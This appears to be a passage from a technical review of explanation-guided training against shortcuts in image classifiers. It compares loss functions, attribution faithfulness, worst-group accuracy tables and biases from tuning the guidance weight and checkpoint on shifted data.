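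The results above are for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. A pretrained ViT-B/16 showed the same pattern, but its accuracy was higher to begin with, which left less to gain.

The explanation losses may have been too weak in some of these experiments. The largest guidance weight was 1, and the invariance loss ranged from about the size of the task loss to a hundred times smaller, with the smallest values mostly in the vision transformer. Ross and colleagues' rule is that the two terms should be roughly equal, which would have required a larger weight where the invariance loss was much smaller. Dembinsky and colleagues reply that even small weights changed the maps and that larger ones changed them little further. But a map can stop changing before the network's behaviour does, so the losses may still have been too weak.

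### Why a tint gets past the mask

With the colour shortcut, sufficiency lost most of its advantage. The explanation losses came closer to matching it, but the gains from both were small and inconsistent.

A small example shows why spatial masks fail here. An image has four pixels, the garment covers the first two, and a red tint marks one of the classes. The garments are grey, so all the red comes from the tint.

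1. An unguided classifier computes the average redness of all four pixels. Its gradient map is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), and EPG is 0.5.
2. Training with an explanation loss moves the weights onto the garment. The classifier now averages the redness of the first two pixels, and its map is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0).
3. The squared, L1, cross-entropy, energy, cosine and ranking losses all reach their lowest possible value for this map.
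4. The tint is the same in every pixel, so both averages are equal. The classifier gives exactly the same output as before for every image.

Removing the background doesn't help either, because the garment itself is tinted and its tint still reveals the class. The same limitation applies to Color MNIST. Recolouring the training images at random would break the link between tint and class. Someone would have to know that colour is the problem, but they wouldn't need a mask.

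### What the networks relied on

Dembinsky and colleagues measured reliance on the shortcut with two sets of artificial images, one showing only the garment on a uniform background and the other showing only the shortcut. They subtracted accuracy on the shortcut images from accuracy on the garment images, so a positive difference means the garment is the more useful cue for the network.

The unguided ResNet-18 relied more on the patch than on the garment at all three strengths. With backgrounds and tints, it relied mostly on the garment when the shortcut was weak, and relied more on the shortcut as its strength increased. This suggests that a small, constant square is easier to learn than a varied set of photographs, even if both predict the label equally well.

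Sufficiency shifted reliance towards the garment most consistently, again for patches and strong backgrounds. However, this measurement is biased towards sufficiency because the garment-only test images have the same form as the images it adds to training, which partly explains the high accuracy on them. Uncertainty has a similar advantage on the shortcut-only images, since it trains the network not to predict a class confidently when the garment is missing. Accuracy on complete images with random shortcuts has neither bias, and it is also higher with sufficiency.

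The invariance and alignment losses increased reliance on the garment in some settings, but less and not as regularly.

### More plausible maps, mixed faithfulness

The same study applied six attribution methods to every network. Input gradients, their average over noisy copies of the image, and integrated gradients all shifted towards the garment after training with the invariance or alignment loss. Maps from LIME, SHAP and occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records the effect, changed less and not always in the same direction. The penalty had acted on input gradients, so the improvement carried over mainly to closely related maps.

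Dembinsky and colleagues measured faithfulness by removing pixels in two orders, from the highest score to the lowest and the reverse. After each step they checked whether the network still predicted its original class. If a map is faithful, the prediction should change early in the first order and late in the second. Their faithfulness metric sums the difference between the two orders over all steps, with much more weight on the early ones.

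For example, with four steps the weights are 1, 0.42, 0.13 and 0.02. If the prediction changes at the first step in one order and at the third step in the other, the orders differ at steps 1 and 2, so the score is 1 + 0.42 = 1.42. If the prediction changes at the first step in both orders, the score is 0.

No objective improved this score reliably. Guidance raised it more often in the vision transformer than in the ResNet-18, especially for LIME, SHAP and occlusion maps that had scored poorly before. In the ResNet-18, the explanation losses raised it mainly for gradient-based maps. With the strongest background shortcut, the sufficiency objective improved the ResNet-18's accuracy on shifted test data and its reliance on the garment, but the score fell for all six attribution methods. With the strongest patch, combining all four objectives improved accuracy on shifted test data, reliance and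 plausibility, but the score also fell.

A lower faithfulness score doesn't necessarily mean that training failed. An unguided network that depends on a single small square is easy to explain, because removing a few highlighted pixels changes its prediction, whereas a network that uses the whole garment may keep its prediction until much of the garment is gone. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest another reason, that training moved the maps towards the garment faster than it moved the network. Both explanations fit the data. A high faithfulness score doesn't show whether the network uses the right features, since an accurate map of a shortcut also scores well.

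The study used input gradients for every explanation loss because Ying and colleagues had found that they worked at least as well as the alternatives, so it compares two losses for only one attribution method. The Waterbirds-100 experiments suggest that Grad-CAM or a map from a deeper layer might have given different results.

### Shortcut labels instead of masks

Medina and colleagues use shortcut labels instead of masks. They keep the attribution method fixed at Grad-CAM and vary the function that compares the label network's map with the shortcut network's map.

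The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. GroupDRO (Sagawa et al.) focuses training on the group with the highest loss and uses no attribution maps. In this version of Colored MNIST, the network classifies digits as below 5 or not, and the correlation between a digit's colour and its label is reversed in the test set. Spawrious contains generated pictures of dogs, and its test set has combinations of breed and background that do not occur in training.

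| Training | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | Spawrious, easy | Spawrious, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1 | 23.7 | 39.6 | 84.1 | 54.9 |
| GroupDRO | 63.8 | 86.0 | 84.1 | 90.3 | 54.4 |
| Mean absolute error | 67.6 | 87.5 | 82.6 | 88.1 | 66.3 |
| Cosine similarity | 66.2 | 85.7 | 84.1 | 87.7 | 64.3 |
| Soft Dice | 65.1 | 86.9 | 83.3 | 81.8 | 54.1 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 66.9 | 85.1 | 84.1 | 87.7 | 38.0 |
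| Structural similarity | 65.9 | 85.1 | 80.9 | 86.0 | 46.1 |

The last five rows are the versions of their method. Soft Dice is the Dice score without a threshold, the Jensen–Shannon distance treats the maps as probability distributions, and structural similarity compares their brightness, contrast and structure.

On the first three datasets, all five versions are far better than ordinary training but within about 4 points of GroupDRO. Most of the improvement probably comes from how the images are sampled. GroupDRO and all five versions draw equally from every group, which directly breaks the link between shortcut and label, while ordinary training draws at random. The published comparison does not include ordinary training with equal sampling, so it doesn't show how much the sampling helps on its own.

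The Colored MNIST results support this interpretation. A digit's colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so separating two coarse maps shouldn't do much to separate the two cues. Models trained with all five functions still scored between 65% and 68%. Because a quarter of the labels are randomly wrong, even a model that identified every digit correctly would score only about 75%.

The hard version of Spawrious is more informative because equal sampling can't supply combinations that are missing from the training set. Mean absolute error beat GroupDRO by 11.9 points there, and cosine similarity beat it by 9.9. The other three functions did no better than ordinary training. Results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 8.7 points for mean absolute error, 13.3 for cosine similarity and 36.1 for the Jensen–Shannon distance.

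The advantage also depends on the network. With ConvNeXt-Base instead of ResNet-50, mean absolute error was still 16 points ahead of ordinary training on this dataset, but only 2.8 points ahead of GroupDRO. With AlexNet, a much older network, every method's worst-group accuracy was near zero. Medina and colleagues attribute this to AlexNet's limited capacity and the poor quality of its Grad-CAM maps. But the lead over GroupDRO shrank on the better network, which doesn't fit well with the idea that better maps make the penalty more useful.

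Medina and colleagues save computation by treating Grad-CAM's channel weights as constants during the update. This avoids second derivatives, but the penalty can then change only the activations, not the weights of the final layer. One pass over the hard Spawrious data took 404 seconds, compared with 207 for ordinary training. They attribute the extra time to the heat maps, but training a second ResNet-50 would roughly double the time by itself.

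### Choosing the guidance weight and the checkpoint

All these numbers depend on how the researchers chose the guidance weight λ and the checkpoint, the saved state of the network that they evaluate. If the shortcut still works in the validation data, choosing either by validation accuracy favors networks that use the shortcut.

We can use the linear model with a reversed shortcut to work out how much shifted data the validation set needs. The model's weights are w₁ = λ/(1 + 2λ) on the true feature and w₂ = 1/(1 + 2λ) on the shortcut. Suppose the shortcut is reversed in a fraction q of the validation examples.

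1. On an ordinary example, the mean squared error is (1 − w₁ − w₂)² + w₁², which equals 2λ²/(1 + 2λ)².
2. On a reversed example, it is (1 − w₁ + w₂)² + w₁², which equals (2λ² + 4λ + 4)/(1 + 2λ)².
3. Weighting the two by 1 − q and q gives a validation error of (2λ² + 4qλ + 4q)/(1 + 2λ)².
4. For q below 0.5, this error is lowest at λ = 3q/(1 − 2q).

| Reversed share of validation set | Chosen λ | Correct sign when the shortcut reverses |
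|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 10% | 0.375 | 5% |
| 25% | 1.5 | 63% |
| 40% | 6 | 80% |
| 50% | As large as possible | 84% |

A few shifted validation examples are not enough if λ is chosen by average error. In this model, at least 20% of the validation examples must be reversed before the chosen λ exceeds 1, the point at which the true feature starts to outweigh the shortcut. A few shifted examples are more useful if the criterion weights every group equally or measures only the worst group's error.

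On Waterbirds-100, Rao and colleagues fixed λ in advance and chose the checkpoint by accuracy on their biased validation images. This accuracy gives little basis for choosing between checkpoints, since all their networks scored between 96% and 99.6% on the familiar groups in testing. With only 600 validation images, a single image changes accuracy by 0.17 percentage points, so chance may decide which of the 350 checkpoints is chosen. This may explain some of the variation between their runs.

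Medina and colleagues chose checkpoints by the mean of average accuracy and worst-group accuracy on validation data. This requires shortcut labels for the validation images, which suits their method because it already needs such labels for training. Someone who has masks but doesn't know the shortcut can't calculate worst-group accuracy.

Dembinsky and colleagues say in the main text that they chose λ by accuracy on the shifted test set, but in an appendix they say that they tuned it on the validation set. If the main text is right, the reported gains are biased upward, because the best of several noisy results tends to be partly lucky.

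We can estimate the size of this effect. They tried five values of λ and took the median of five runs for each. Suppose that a loss doesn't change performance and that individual runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. A median of five runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.54 points, and the best of five such medians is on average about 0.6 points above the true value. Averaging over datasets doesn't remove this bias, because the selection is done separately for each one. A useless loss would therefore appear to gain about 0.6 points, a substantial part of the 1.6 points reported for the explanation losses. Sufficiency went through the same selection, so its lead is harder to explain this way.

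Checkpoints for the guided networks were chosen by the full validation loss, including the explanation loss, and those for the unguided networks by validation accuracy. The guided checkpoints were therefore selected partly for plausible attribution maps.

Other studies also had access to shifted data. Friedrich and colleagues tuned on the shifted test images, and Viviano and colleagues used validation images with the reversed shortcut in their main comparison. Chefer and colleagues, however, tuned only on ordinary ImageNet images and still gained accuracy on shifted ones.

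The criterion used to choose λ can also change which objective looks best. Dembinsky and colleagues repeated their analysis with λ chosen for reliance on the garment, for plausibility or for faithfulness. An objective that did well on one criterion often did not do well on the others. Choosing λ by the explanation loss or by EPG would favour the invariance and alignment losses, which had a small effect on accuracy in shifted test sets.

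Masks can help build shifted validation data from biased images. For Waterbirds-100, one could cut the birds out of the validation images and paste them onto backgrounds from the other class. The cut-outs may look unnatural, and a rough box would include some of the original background, but accuracy on these images would still fall if the network relied on the background. The approach works only when the shortcut lies outside the mask. If the shortcut is the tint of a garment, for example, pasting the garment onto a new background doesn't remove it.
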